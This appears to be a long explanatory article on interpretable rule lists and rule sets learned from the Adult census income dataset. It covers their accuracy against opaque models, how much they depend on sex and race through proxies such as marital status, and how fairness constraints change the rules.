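| Managerial job, bachelor's degree, male, no capital loss | No capital gain and no capital loss |
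| | Clerical job, female, no capital gain |

A reader can't easily tell from these rules what the model would predict, though the paper calls them intuitive. The manager in the second record matches two rules for "above", because he is married and because he is a male manager with a bachelor's degree. He also matches a rule for "not above", because he has no capital gain or loss. The clerk in the first record matches no rule in either column. To predict either man's income, a reader also needs to know what the model does when rules conflict or when none apply.

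The program found the rule "married" most often, but predicting "above" for all married people and "not above" for everyone else would be right only 71% of the time, which is worse than always predicting "not above". Sex appears in three of the nine rules, always with male linked to "above" and female to "not above".

*IMLI* (2020) gives a single rule with 28 conditions, nearly all of them exclusions. The rule predicts that a person earns above $50,000 if, among other things, their marital status is not divorced, separated or never married, their education level is above 10, and their country of origin is not one of 11 listed. Three conditions exclude low levels of schooling that "above 10" already rules out. Five exclusions for marital status leave only people who are widowed or living with a civilian spouse. Apart from some excluded jobs, employers and countries, the rule therefore mostly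 reduces to being married with at least an associate degree.

### Which features appear most often

Three other papers print rules for Adult:

- Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, had a language model write rules one at a time. They show one that their program kept: married, education level 13 or higher, at least 40 hours a week and aged 30 or over.
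- *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (2025) uses rules to describe what activates the internal features of a neural network. All nine of the rules counted here begin with "not married" and include a limit on education.
- *Summarize-Exemplify-Reflect* (2025) shows three rules that a language model drew from examples, about education, capital gains and types of job.

The table counts how many models use each feature at least once. The seven lists by Aïvodji and colleagues have their own column because they come from the same program and data, six of them with different fairness requirements.

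| Feature | Lists by Aïvodji and colleagues (of 7) | Models in the other papers (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 4 | 5 |
| Marital status or relationship | 5 | 4 |
| Capital gain | 7 | 3 |
| Capital loss | 6 | 1 |
| Occupation | 1 | 3 |
| Age | 2 | 2 |
| Hours per week | 2 | 1 |
| Sex | Withheld | 1 |
| Race | 0 | 0 |

Education, marriage and capital gains are clearly the most common features. Less common ones may be undercounted, because the sample is small and some of the papers print only part of a model.

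None of the models uses race, although the column was available to both *SOAR* and Kumar and colleagues. A condition on race alone would never change a prediction, because most people in every racial category earn less than $50,000. Sex has the same limitation, and it adds little once a model includes marital status, because husbands and wives in Adult have similar rates of high income. Rules without race can still contain proxies for it. *IMLI* excludes Jamaica, Vietnam and the Dominican Republic, among other countries, and Sharma's test flagged all three as markers of race.

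### Why capital gains give short rules

Kumar and colleagues publish the candidates from which their language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, chose its first rule. They give the results as weights, which can be converted into numbers of people. The training sample had 250 people, 60 of them with incomes above $50,000.

| Candidate rule | High earners matched (of 60) | Others matched (of 190) | Share above $50,000 |
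|---|---|---|---|
| Capital gain above $7,000 | 12 | 0 | 100% |
| Married, education level 13 or higher | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| The same, working 40 hours or more | 17 | 8 | 68% |
| The same, aged 30 or over | 17 | 6 | 74% |

A rule with one condition on capital gains matches a fifth of the high earners in this sample and no one else. Adding conditions could not make it more precise, which is why rules about capital gains are short. But the rule matches fewer than 5% of the people in the sample and misses the other 48 high earners.

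For people without a large capital gain, no other feature is nearly as decisive. Marital status divides them into two large groups. Few of the unmarried people earn more than $50,000, while slightly under half of the married people do. Education then splits the married group into people who mostly earn more than $50,000 and people who mostly earn less. Adding conditions on working hours and age removes some of the remaining errors, but each condition makes the rule apply to fewer people.

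The language model chose the last of the four candidates, although the capital-gain rule scored higher (0.32 against 0.25). Kumar and colleagues' program scores rules by rewarding them for matching high earners and penalizing them for matching others. The model may have chosen the lower-scoring rule because the instructions asked for one that matched a large cluster of people.

Capital gains and losses also account for most of the accuracy of the short rule lists. One list by Aïvodji and colleagues uses nothing else and is right 82.3% of the time, about seven points better than always predicting "not above". Their list with marriage, education and employer is only 0.6 points better than that. Marriage and education may help more in models that can combine them with age, hours and occupation.

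The same attributes describe people who earn less than $50,000. The most widely active feature listed in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* responds strongly to 15,294 people in the training data. The rule "not married, education level below 13, capital gain of at most $8,028" covers 76% of them.

### How much accuracy do readable models lose?

The loss is about one percentage point or less in the comparisons of readable and opaque models on the same data. The table shows results from two papers. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* used ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set. Kumar and colleagues trained each program on the same samples of 1,200 people and tested it on a held-out quarter of the dataset.

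| Model | Form | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Ten-fold cross-validation** | | |
| RIPPER | Rule set | 83.6% |
| Column generation | Rule set | 83.5% |
| CART | Decision tree | 83.1% |
| Random forest | 100 trees | 84.7% |
| **1,200 training records** | | |
| Greedy rule list | Rule list | 77.5% |
| CORELS | Rule list | 82.2% |
| Boosted stumps | Many one-question trees | 84.2% |
| SLIPPER | Weighted rules | 84.4% |
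| CLIPPER | Weighted rules written by a language model | 84.6% |

In the first comparison, the random forest is 1.1 points more accurate than the best rule set. All the models used the same yes-or-no conditions, with numeric columns cut at every tenth percentile. More than 90% of people have no capital gains, so every cut point for that column is zero, and no model could learn a threshold such as $5,119. Finer cuts would probably help both the forest and the rule sets, so the gap could grow or shrink.

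In the second comparison, CORELS is far more accurate than the greedy rule list but less accurate than the weighted rules. Its proof of optimality covers only lists made from its own candidate conditions, so other kinds of model can be more accurate. SLIPPER gives each rule a weight, based on how many high earners and how many others it matches, and adds up the weights of all the rules that apply to a person. Its models are somewhat harder to read than a rule list because several rules can contribute to one prediction, but they are still small. Across the seven datasets that Kumar and colleagues compared at this sample size, half of SLIPPER's models had eight rules or fewer, and half of CLIPPER's had 12 or fewer.

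Koike recently compared boosted trees with other models, using AUC instead of accuracy. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen high earner a higher score than a randomly chosen person earning below $50,000. XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, scored 0.928. The EBM also scored 0.928, or 0.929 with pairs of features, so using an additive model did not lower AUC. NODE-GAM, an additive model built with neural-network methods, scored 0.918. An ordinary five-layer neural network scored 0.897, below even logistic regression at 0.907.

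Koike ran XGBoost with its default settings and did not tune the neural network, so both might do better with tuning. The comparison also omits tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many different tables. Koike's own method, which replaces the irregular curves with 15 simple hill- or valley-shaped functions, scored 0.912. Most of the drop in score in this experiment therefore came from making an additive model easier to read, not from choosing an additive model.

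Results from different papers cannot be compared directly. None of these experiments used the dataset's own training and test split. Koike lists 13,379 records for Adult, just over a quarter of the full dataset. Kumar and colleagues removed native-country, and *NN2Rules* (2022), which extracts rule lists from neural networks, removed relationship, race and three other columns before training. The differences between readable and opaque models are small enough that such choices could hide or reverse them.

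Language models raise a further difficulty because they may already contain information about Adult. With 2,000 training records, CLIPPER reached 85.1% accuracy, slightly ahead of SLIPPER's 84.7%. With 250 records, replacing the names of all columns and categories with meaningless codes raised CLIPPER's error rate from 17.6% to 19.7%, about the same as SLIPPER's 19.3%. Kumar and colleagues attribute CLIPPER's advantage to background knowledge, such as how education and marriage relate to income. But Adult has been public since 1996 and appears in many tutorials, so the language model may also have memorized rules that other people had already found in the dataset.

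## How much do these rules depend on sex and race?

Rules learned from Adult seem to depend very little on sex directly, but they depend heavily on marital status. Because many working wives are missing from the data, a rule about marriage treats men and women very differently. Most of the evidence comes from a few decision trees and from black-box models. No study covered here removes sex from a rule list or rule set and compares the results, and there is even less evidence about race.

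### Four tests

Researchers use four tests to find out whether a model depends on a sensitive attribute. The table describes them for sex, but they work the same way for race.

| Test | Procedure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | Read the rules and look for sex | Proxies |
| Switching | Change each person's sex, keep everything else, and compare the predictions | Proxies |
| Deletion | Remove the sex column, retrain, and compare accuracy and the gap between men and women | Dependence through proxies, which can leave both figures unchanged |
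| Neutralizing | Remove or scramble the proxies as well, and compare again | Proxies that nobody identified |

The naming test can also wrongly flag a rule that mentions sex but never affects a prediction. The neutralizing test can overstate dependence, because most proxies in Adult also predict income independently of sex and race.

A one-line rule shows how much the results can differ. It predicts "above" for everyone who is married and living with a civilian spouse, and "not above" for everyone else. About 61% of the men in Adult and 15% of the women have this marital status, so the rule has a demographic parity gap of 46 percentage points, more than twice the 19-point gap in the labels. But it has no direct dependence on sex, because it does not use the sex column. Switching a person's sex or deleting the column never changes its output.

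The rule is only an illustration and a poor classifier, with an accuracy of about 71%. Judging by the income rates of husbands and wives, it correctly classifies about 89% of high-earning men but only 63% of high-earning women, so its equal opportunity gap is about 27 points.

Only the neutralizing test detects the rule's dependence on sex. If each person received the marital status of someone chosen at random from the whole dataset, men and women would be "married" equally often and the gap would disappear, but accuracy would fall from 71% to about 52%.

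Most of this 19-point loss comes from breaking the link between marital status and income within each sex, rather than from losing marital status as a proxy for sex. If marital status were scrambled separately among men and among women, it would predict sex as well as before, but accuracy would still fall by about 15 points.

### Checking every possible person

*SOAR*, one of the published rule sets, mentions sex three times. Finding even one pair of people who differ only in sex but get different predictions would prove that the predictions depend directly on sex.

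An unmarried male manager who lives alone and has a bachelor's degree, a capital gain of $2,000 and no capital loss matches only one of the nine rules. That rule predicts "above" for male managers with bachelor's degrees and no capital losses. A woman with the same record matches no rule. The model therefore depends directly on sex, unless it also predicts "above" for people who match no rule, which is unlikely when three-quarters of people are below the income threshold.

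Changing a person's sex does not always change whether a rule that mentions sex applies to them. One rule predicts "not above" for women in clerical jobs without capital gains. The clerk in Adult's first record is a man with a capital gain of $2,174, so the rule would not apply to him even if he were a woman.

One can do this check exhaustively for a decision tree by asking, for every pair of leaves where one predicts "above" and the other "not above", whether changing only a person's sex could move them from one leaf to the other. If no pair allows this, the tree does not depend directly on sex. A tree with six leaves has at most nine such pairs, so a reader could check them by hand. For larger trees and rule sets, a program that solves logical constraints can do the search.

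Switching sex in Adult's 48,842 records covers only those records, whereas an exhaustive check covers people who are not in the dataset. But it can also produce impossible people, such as a woman listed as "Husband". *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by also changing "Husband" to "Wife" when it switches a man's sex to female.

The result can depend on whether the sex column changes alone or the relationship column changes with it. For example, a rule might predict "above" for husbands and "not above" for everyone else. If only the sex column changes, as in the strict definition of direct dependence, no prediction changes, so the rule has no direct dependence on sex. If the relationship column changes too, the prediction changes for every husband and wife, or 45% of the people in Adult.

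### Deleting sex from a decision tree

The clearest deletion experiment on Adult is by Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. They trained a C4.5 decision tree on all the columns except fnlwgt, then another without sex, and evaluated both by ten-fold cross-validation.

The gap between men and women was 16.48 percentage points with sex as an input and 16.65 points without it. Changing the predictions for only about 28 women would account for the difference. Kamiran and Calders call the persistence of the gap the redlining effect: discrimination remains after a sensitive attribute is removed because other columns are correlated with that attribute.

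The test can find a difference. In the same test on Dutch census data from 2001, deleting the sex attribute cut the gap from 34.9 to 17.9 points.

The gap could stay the same even if the two trees treated individuals differently, for example if one woman gained a prediction of "above" and another lost hers. Kamiran and Calders do not report a person-by-person comparison of the predictions, which would settle this, or the size of the trees. C4.5 can grow very large trees on Adult, as Kohavi found in 1996, so their result is evidence about tree learning in general more than about rules that fit on a page.

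### Why deletion changes so little

Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, ran a similar experiment on logistic regression, a decision tree with at most five levels, and gradient boosting, which combines many small trees. They measured fairness as the share of women predicted to be "above" divided by the same share for men. This ratio is 0.36 in Adult's labels and was lower in the models' predictions. Deleting sex left both the ratio and the accuracy almost unchanged.

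They suggest that the models reconstruct sex from the remaining columns, which is possible because other columns predict sex with about 85% accuracy. A simpler explanation is that sex adds little information about income once a model has marital status. Among husbands, wives, other men and other women, fewer than half in each group have high incomes. Someone who knew only a person's marital status would therefore guess "not above", and learning the person's sex would not change the guess.

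If a model were reconstructing sex, it would use any feature that predicts sex, including features that have nothing to do with income. A model that uses marriage because it predicts income would produce a gap between men and women even without inferring sex, because Adult contains far more husbands than wives.

Besse and colleagues' design favors the explanation based on marriage. Before training, they removed the relationship column as redundant but kept marital status. The relationship column held the clearest markers of sex in the dataset. If the models' predictions had depended mainly on reconstructing sex, losing these markers should have made the sex column harder to replace, yet deleting that column still made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues' causal analysis also fits this explanation, since it attributed only 2.5 points of the gap in the labels to the direct path from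 sex to income.

Accuracy would have fallen if sex had been a proxy for something that Adult does not record. Kamiran and Calders give the example of a bank that cannot observe whether an applicant's family would help to repay a mortgage. If family support differs between ethnic groups, the bank could predict defaults better by using ethnicity as a proxy, which they note would be illegal. Adult has no column for childcare, so sex could have been a proxy for that. The stable accuracy suggests that sex adds little beyond marriage, hours and the other columns, at least for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000.

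The gap also does not arise simply because women are a minority in the data. Besse and colleagues repeated the comparison with 16,192 randomly chosen men, to match the number of women, and the results were very similar.

### Switching sex

Researchers in France use paired tests to detect discrimination, and French courts have accepted these tests as evidence since 2006. A tester compares how an employer or landlord responds to two applicants who differ only in a protected characteristic. Besse and colleagues asked whether such tests would work on an algorithm.

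They ran each person through each model twice, once as a man and once as a woman, and kept the more favorable prediction. The altered models pass every paired test, because switching a person's sex only swaps the two predictions being compared. The change barely moved the errors or the ratio between women's and men's rates. It would have raised many women's predictions to "above" if the original models had often given women the less favorable prediction for their sex alone.

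This suggests, but does not prove, that the models depended little on sex directly. Some men may also have received a better prediction as women, which would hide part of the effect on the ratio. Besse and colleagues show these results in charts without exact figures. They conclude that a paired test cannot detect discrimination by an algorithm when other variables carry the same information as sex.

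In another experiment, they deliberately increased direct dependence on sex by training one model on men and another on women, so that a person's sex determined which model made the prediction. Even so, the ratio moved closer to equality for all three types of model, while accuracy stayed fairly stable. The ratio improved more for logistic regression and the decision tree than for gradient boosting.

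The missing wives may explain this result. In Adult, wives are slightly more likely than husbands to have high incomes, while other women are less likely than other men to have them. An ordinary logistic regression adds one fixed amount to the score for being male, so it cannot represent both patterns. A separate model for women can give marriage a larger weight and predict "above" for more wives. A model's direct dependence on sex is therefore a poor guide to the size of its gap.

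### Direct dependence in neural networks

Akash and colleagues looked for direct dependence in 12 neural networks trained on Adult, with accuracies between 79% and 85%. They used three existing programs that search for individual discrimination, meaning records whose prediction changes when a protected attribute (here sex, race or age) changes.

Each program ran for an hour. One found 7,000 to 8,500 such records per network, and another found 24,000 to 74,000. These counts do not show how many people in Adult would be affected, because the programs generate new records and concentrate on areas where discrimination seems likely. The counts also depend on how long the programs run. The main results do not separate sex from race or age.

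The researchers then trained a decision tree to distinguish these records from ones where the prediction stayed the same. Each path to a leaf labeled "unfair" is a rule that describes where a network discriminates. For one of the search programs, they report more than 430 rules per network, averaging at least 14 conditions each, so most are hard to read. In two of the networks, though, a single two-condition rule covered more than half of the discriminatory records.

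These results are compatible with the small effects that Besse and colleagues found, because a network can have many borderline cases in which sex decides the outcome without those cases making much difference to the overall rates for men and women. The rules here describe where a network is unfair and do not predict income. Akash and colleagues also tested six short rule-based programs, but those made hiring decisions or predicted reoffending and did not involve Adult.

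### Finding a proxy inside a tree

A model can use a proxy for race or sex even if its predictions show no gap between groups. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes a bank that offers loans to people in mostly white ZIP codes. To hide this, the bank also makes offers to people elsewhere who have shown little interest in a loan. Black and white people can then receive offers at the same rate, even though the bank still uses ZIP code as a proxy for race.

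To detect such cases, Datta and colleagues look inside the model. They break it into components, such as a question in a decision tree or a whole branch, and measure two things about each one. *Association* is how closely the component's answer X corresponds to the sensitive attribute Z:

Association = 1 − [ H(X | Z) + H(Z | X) ] / H(X, Z)

H measures uncertainty. H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about X and Z together. The score is 1 if X and Z determine each other and 0 if they are independent.

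*Influence* is the chance that the model's prediction for a person would change if the component gave the answer it gives for another, randomly chosen person:

Influence = P( prediction with own answer ≠ prediction with another person's answer )

A component counts as a proxy in use if both scores reach thresholds the analyst chooses. People then decide whether the use is acceptable, for example because a business needs the information.

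Datta and colleagues deleted sex from Adult, trained a decision tree, and examined every component. The test at the root, which applies to every person, used relationship and had a significant association with sex and considerable influence. They had converted the relationship categories to numbers, and the root tested whether the number was at most 0.5. If they numbered the categories alphabetically from zero, this test separates husbands from everyone else. A reader could have found this proxy in the first line of the tree, but the association and influence scores also cover components that are deeper in the tree or that reveal sex only in combination.

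Adult's published counts are enough to calculate both scores for simple rules. Being a husband has an association of about 0.21 with sex. This is low, even though almost every husband is a man, because a person who isn't a husband could be a man or a woman. Being married and living with a civilian spouse has an association of only about 0.08. Its influence in the one-line marriage rule is about 0.50, the highest possible for a yes-or-no question that decides the prediction alone. An association threshold of 0.1 would therefore not flag the marriage rule, despite its 46-point gap.

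Datta and colleagues also wrote a program that replaces parts of a model with constants until no component exceeds both thresholds. On Adult, it kept the relationship question at the root and removed a lower question about whether a person's education level was below 12. This reduced both the influence of the relationship question and the association between the whole tree's predictions and sex. A proxy at the root has influence only if the two sides of the tree below it give different predictions, and the education question presumably caused them to differ.

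They prove that no definition of proxy use based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements:

- A model that is given the sensitive attribute and whose output depends on it uses it.
- Replacing an input with a formula that predicts it perfectly from the other inputs does not remove the use.
- Adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- A model whose inputs are all independent of the attribute does not use it.

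A proxy can cancel out when the parts of a model combine, so it can't be detected from the inputs and outputs alone. Datta and colleagues' definition of a proxy therefore depends on how the model is written, and two trees that make identical predictions can get different results. Someone could hide a proxy by rewriting the model, and Datta and colleagues state that their method does not protect against this. Interpretable classifiers have an advantage here because the method needs access to a model's components.

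### Neutralizing the proxies

Kamiran and Calders extended their deletion experiment to a decision tree, naive Bayes and a method that predicts from the three most similar records, removing the column most correlated with sex, then the next, and so on. As more columns were removed, the gap typically shrank, but so did accuracy. We would expect this if the columns are informative about both sex and income.

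Deleting a whole column is a crude way to neutralize a proxy, because it can also remove other useful information. For example, the relationship column includes the value "Own-child", which reveals little about sex but describes people who rarely have high incomes.

A gentler method, which Datta and colleagues attribute to Adler and colleagues, obscures what the other columns reveal about the sensitive attribute, then measures how much accuracy an existing model loses. The loss estimates the attribute's indirect influence. The method works on models whose rules are hidden, but it relies on another program to learn how the columns relate to the sensitive attribute. Any relationship that this program misses stays in the data.

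Sharma proposes to adjust a proxy instead of deleting it. A lender might find, for example, that a very long credit history reveals an applicant's age. It could cap the length at some value, so that the feature no longer singles out older people but still provides some information about risk. Sharma's general method trains a program to calculate a correction for each person from the features that are not proxies:

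adjusted feature = original feature + correction

Training minimizes the feature's proxy capacity plus a penalty on the size of the corrections. The sensitive attribute is needed only to identify proxies and train the program.

This adjustment would probably underestimate how much the rules depend on sex and race. It ensures that no single feature reveals a group too clearly, but several features together may still do so. Proxies could therefore still contribute to a model's gap even if the gap stayed the same after the adjustment.

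### Equally accurate rules can depend on sex differently

Models with similar accuracy can use sex in very different ways. The table compares five simple rules, with figures calculated from Adult's published counts.

| Predict "above" for | Accuracy | Names sex | Predictions changed by switching sex alone | Gap, men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married people | 71–72% | No | None | 46 points |
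| Married men | 71–72% | Yes | 46% | 61 points |
| Husbands | 71–72% | No | None | 60 points |
| Married women | 76% | Yes | 46% | −15 points |
| Nobody | 76% | No | None | 0 points |

The rules for married men and for husbands make nearly the same predictions, but only the rule for married men uses sex, and only its predictions change when sex changes. The rule for married women is about as accurate as never predicting "above", though it depends directly on sex and favors women.

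This is possible because wives in Adult are almost evenly split between high and low incomes, so a model loses little by predicting either. If a group makes up a share w of the data and a share p of its members have high incomes, changing the prediction for the whole group changes accuracy by

w × |1 − 2p|

Wives are 4.8% of the data and 47.5% of them have high incomes, so switching their prediction changes accuracy by only about a quarter of a percentage point. But wives are 14% of the women, so the switch changes the share of women predicted to be "above" by 14 points. Switching the prediction for husbands would change accuracy by about four points, because they are a much larger group and slightly less evenly split.

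When features carry overlapping information, a program can often use one in place of another with little loss of accuracy, and which one it uses may depend on small details of the training data. Statisticians call a collection of models with nearly the same accuracy a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

The published rule lists for Adult show some of this variation. Aïvodji and colleagues give one list that uses only capital gains and losses, and a longer one that uses marital status, education and employer. The shorter list is 0.6 points less accurate and does not use marital status, which the longer list relies on for more than half of the dataset. A claim about how much the rules depend on sex therefore applies only to the particular list it describes.

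The simpler list probably also has a much smaller gap than the one-line marriage rule, because few people have large capital gains. A rule that predicts "above" for 5% of the dataset can have a gap of at most about 7.5 points, even if everyone it selects is a man.

Measuring the full range for Adult would require finding all the rule lists or trees within, say, one percentage point of the best accuracy, then reporting the lowest and highest dependence on sex among them. None of these studies does this. The 14-point change from reversing the prediction for wives suggests the range is wide, at least among models simple enough to treat all wives alike.

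### Evidence on rule lists, rule sets and race

The deletion experiments cover two decision trees and several models that are not made of rules. Aïvodji and colleagues withheld sex from all seven of their rule lists, so they have no lists trained with it for comparison. *SOAR* used sex but gives no results for a model trained without it. The explanation based on marriage should also apply to rule lists and rule sets, because most of the published ones rely on marital status, but this is an inference that no one has tested by training them with and without sex.

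None of the 12 published models counted earlier names race in a condition, so switching a person's race would not change any model's prediction. Kamiran and Calders, and Datta and colleagues, tested only sex on Adult. Besse and colleagues began with both race and sex but ran their deletion and switching experiments only on sex, because it had the clearer effect.

Besse and colleagues measured how the models' predictions differed by race, after merging the categories into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian". In Adult's labels, non-Caucasian people are 0.60 times as likely as Caucasian people to have high incomes, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.57 to 0.64. The ratio was lower in the predictions of logistic regression, gradient boosting and a neural network, but not in those of the decision tree. The tree may have depended less on proxies for race, though we can't tell from a gap in predictions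 which columns produced it.

Rules can depend on race through country of birth, but this affects few people. *IMLI*, for example, never predicts "above" for people born in Jamaica. They make up only about 2% of the Black people in Adult, so this exclusion can change the rate of "above" predictions for Black people by at most about two percentage points.

Marital status and household role could matter much more. The relationship value "Unmarried" applies to about 24% of Black people in Adult and 9% of everyone else. A list that predicts "not above" for single people will probably do so more often for Black people, even though it has no condition on race or country. None of these studies reports the size of this effect for a rule list or rule set. Adult and the rules are both published, so anyone could calculate it by applying a list to the dataset and comparing the predictions by race.

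## Can the rules be made fairer, and can readable rules hide unfairness?

Programs can learn rules from Adult that treat men and women more alike. The loss in accuracy can be too small to measure or as large as about three percentage points, depending largely on which gap the rules have to close. But very similar programs can write a short, fair-looking rule list that falsely explains an unfair model.

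### A rule list with a fairness limit

Aïvodji and colleagues call their variant of CORELS, which produced the seven rule lists for Adult, FairCORELS. It adds one requirement to the original search:

minimize: share of records misclassified + λ × number of rules

subject to: gap between men and women ≤ ε

The user chooses the limit ε and one of six measures of the gap. The program requires each person's sex during training to calculate the gap, but it never uses sex as a condition, so applying the finished list doesn't require knowing a person's sex.

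CORELS builds lists from the top and discards an unfinished list if no completion of it could beat the best list so far. FairCORELS keeps this test and adds a fairness check. It completes each surviving list with an "otherwise" prediction, then calculates the errors and the gap. The completed list becomes the new best only if it has a lower objective and its gap is within the limit. In either case, FairCORELS then extends the unfinished list with each of Adult's 144 candidate conditions that it does not already contain. It cannot discard an unfinished list for being unfair, because a later rule might bring the gap within the limit.

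The limit makes the search harder because fair lists tend to have more errors. The best list found so far is therefore easier to beat, and the program can discard fewer unfinished lists. Bounds on unfairness would let the program discard more, but Aïvodji and colleagues leave designing them to future work. Because they also capped the search on Adult, their fair lists may be further from the best possible than their unrestricted list.

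They ran the program with 60 different limits for each measure, using five-fold cross-validation, and kept each result that no other result beat on both error and gap. The table shows their unrestricted list next to one with a limit on the demographic parity gap.

| Rule | No fairness limit | Limit on the demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital gain of $5,119 or more: "above" | Capital gain of $5,119 or more: "above" |
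| 2 | Single: "not above" | Not in a professional job: "not above" |
| 3 | Private employer and bachelor's degree: "above" | More than 50 hours a week and private employer: "not above" |
| 4 | Master's degree or doctorate: "above" | Aged 36 to 61: "above" |
| 5 | Capital loss of $1,882 to $1,978: "above" | |
| Otherwise | "Not above" | "Not above" |
| **Accuracy** | 82.9% | 80.1% |
| **Demographic parity gap** | 9.1 points | 1.9 points |

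The fair list drops marital status, an obvious way to shrink the gap. Because so many wives are missing from Adult, the limit also partly corrects for how the donors filtered the data.

Its third rule is an odd description of who earns a lot. A 40-year-old in a professional job at a private company is classified as "above" if they work 45 hours a week but "not above" if they work 55. Long hours usually go with higher incomes, but men in Adult also work longer hours than women, so the rule probably serves to reduce the number of men predicted to be "above". Readers can see whom this rule disadvantages, which would be harder in a neural network because a similar adjustment would be spread over many weights.

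The limit lowers accuracy by 2.8 points, more than a third of the unrestricted list's lead over always predicting "not above". The unrestricted list's error rate is already far above the 6% minimum that parity requires, so the loss comes from having to reach near-equal rates with a handful of simple conditions.

### Five other measures, and two identical lists

Aïvodji and colleagues also publish one list for each of the other measures. *Predictive parity* compares the share of "above" predictions that are correct for men and for women, and *predictive equality* compares their false positive rates. The third column shows the unrestricted list's gap on each measure.

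| Measure with a limit | What it compares | Gap without limit | Gap with limit | Accuracy | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | "Above" predictions | 9.1 | 1.9 | 80.1% | 4 |
| Predictive parity | Correctness of "above" predictions | 26.5 | 3.6 | 81.9% | 5 |
| Conditional use accuracy equality | Correctness of both predictions | 26.5 | 5.6 | 82.3% | 5 |
| Equal opportunity | High earners found | 1.3 | 0.8 | 82.3% | 5 |
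| Equalized odds | High earners found, and false positives | 1.0 | 0.6 | 82.3% | 5 |
| Predictive equality | False positives | 0.7 | 0.1 | 82.8% | 5 |

On the last three measures, the unrestricted list already had almost no gap. The equal opportunity list makes the same predictions as the unrestricted one. It contains the same five rules, and only the order of the last three rules differs. All three predict "above", so their order doesn't affect anyone's prediction.

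Two identical classifiers must have the same accuracy and fairness on the same people, so the reported differences of 0.6 points in accuracy and half a point in the fairness gap must come from testing the lists on different records. Differences of this size are about what chance would produce, because the standard error of accuracy on a fifth of the 30,300 records is about half a point. The lists for equalized odds and predictive equality therefore show no clear loss of accuracy or gain in fairness. The 2.8-point loss of accuracy under demographic parity is too large to explain by chance, and so are the reductions in the two largest gaps.

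Aïvodji and colleagues report demographic parity gaps on Adult for other kinds of fair model. At about 80% accuracy, a logistic regression with a fairness constraint had a gap of about 5 points, and LAFTR, a neural network trained to keep a second network from predicting people's sex, had a gap of about 2.5. The rule list above, with 80.1% accuracy and a gap of 1.9 points, is at least as good as either. With error rates of up to 21% allowed, LAFTR did better, with a gap of 0.4 points against 1.7 for FairCORELS. Readable rules therefore do about as well here as other fair models unless the limit on the gap is very strict, although a single printed list is weaker evidence than an average over several tests.

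### Rule sets with an equal opportunity limit

Günlük and Lawless (2021), in *Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification*, added fairness limits to column generation, the method that builds a rule set by repeatedly searching for one more useful rule. For equal opportunity, they require that

| share of high-earning men whom no rule matches − share of high-earning women whom no rule matches | ≤ ε

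This creates a loophole. The program has a variable for each high earner that is 1 if the rules miss that person and 0 if they find them. Without a fairness limit, it has no reason to record someone as missed whom a rule matches, because that only adds to the errors. With a limit, it could record a few high-earning men as missed and close the gap on paper. Günlük and Lawless prevent this with a further constraint for each high earner:

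C × missed + 2 × number of rules that match the person ≤ C

C is the largest complexity they allow (rules plus conditions). Every rule has at least one condition and adds at least two to the complexity, so a rule set can have at most C/2 rules. If "missed" is 0, the constraint always holds. If "missed" is 1, it holds only when no rule matches the person.

Without a limit on the equal opportunity gap, their rule sets for Adult were 82.5% accurate and had a gap of 7.6 points. In two further experiments, they measured how much a limit reduces accuracy. In one, accuracy was 81.7% with a limit of 50 points, which is hardly a restriction, and 81.4% with a limit of 2.5 points. In the other, it fell from 81.6% to 80.5%. The limit therefore reduced accuracy by 0.3 to 1.1 points, but the results varied by up to about a point from one part of the data to another.

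The fair rule sets are long. Their average complexity on Adult rose from 50.5 with the loosest limit to 59.9 with a limit of one point. For example, a set of 15 rules with three conditions each has a complexity of 60. Counted the same way, the unrestricted rule list in the first table has a complexity of 11, and the fair rule list has 9.

It is also hard to know whether a limit of one or two points holds for new people. In ten-fold cross-validation on the training file, each test part contains only about 120 high-earning women, so the share of them that the rules find has a standard error of more than four points. Günlük and Lawless's charts for the stricter equalized odds measure show that the gap never exceeded the limit on training data but sometimes did on new data.

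Unlike Aïvodji and colleagues, Günlük and Lawless let the rules use the sensitive attribute. They print no rule set for Adult, but they do print one learned from the COMPAS records of criminal defendants. It has one rule for Black defendants, which applies only to men, and another for everyone else. The share of reoffenders it misses differs by just one percentage point between the two races, yet it misses every Black woman who reoffends. Günlük and Lawless point this out and suggest adding limits for each combination of race and sex.

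Lumadjeng and colleagues applied similar limits to weighted rules. Their measure of unfairness adds up two gaps between men and women, one in the error rate for high earners and one in the error rate for everyone else. A random forest of shallow trees had an accuracy of 79.5% on Adult and a combined gap of 11.0 points. When they selected and weighted rules from such a forest under a fairness limit, accuracy rose to 85.1% and the gap fell to 2.7 points. On average, about three rules apply to each person, and each rule has about three conditions.

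Accuracy rose because the forest was a weak starting point and choosing new weights for its rules improved it, not because of the limit. Rules from gradient boosting, a stronger model, lost 0.7 points of accuracy and still had a combined gap of 8.8 points. The results may also look somewhat better than they should, because Lumadjeng and colleagues report the limit that worked best on the test records.

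### Relabeling the leaves of a tree

A decision tree can be made fairer without changing its questions. In *Discrimination aware decision tree learning*, Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2010) proposed training a tree and then changing the predictions in some of its leaves.

Switching a leaf's prediction, like switching the prediction for wives, loses little accuracy if the leaf is small or its people are almost evenly split between high and low incomes. Switching it from "above" to "not above" also lowers the demographic parity gap by the share of all men who fall in the leaf minus the share of all women who do. The table shows two invented leaves that a tree might label "above".

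| | Leaf A | Leaf B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all people | 5% | 2% |
| Share with high incomes | 60% | 90% |
| Share of all men | 7% | 2.5% |
| Share of all women | 1% | 1% |
| Accuracy lost by switching | 1.0 point | 1.6 points |
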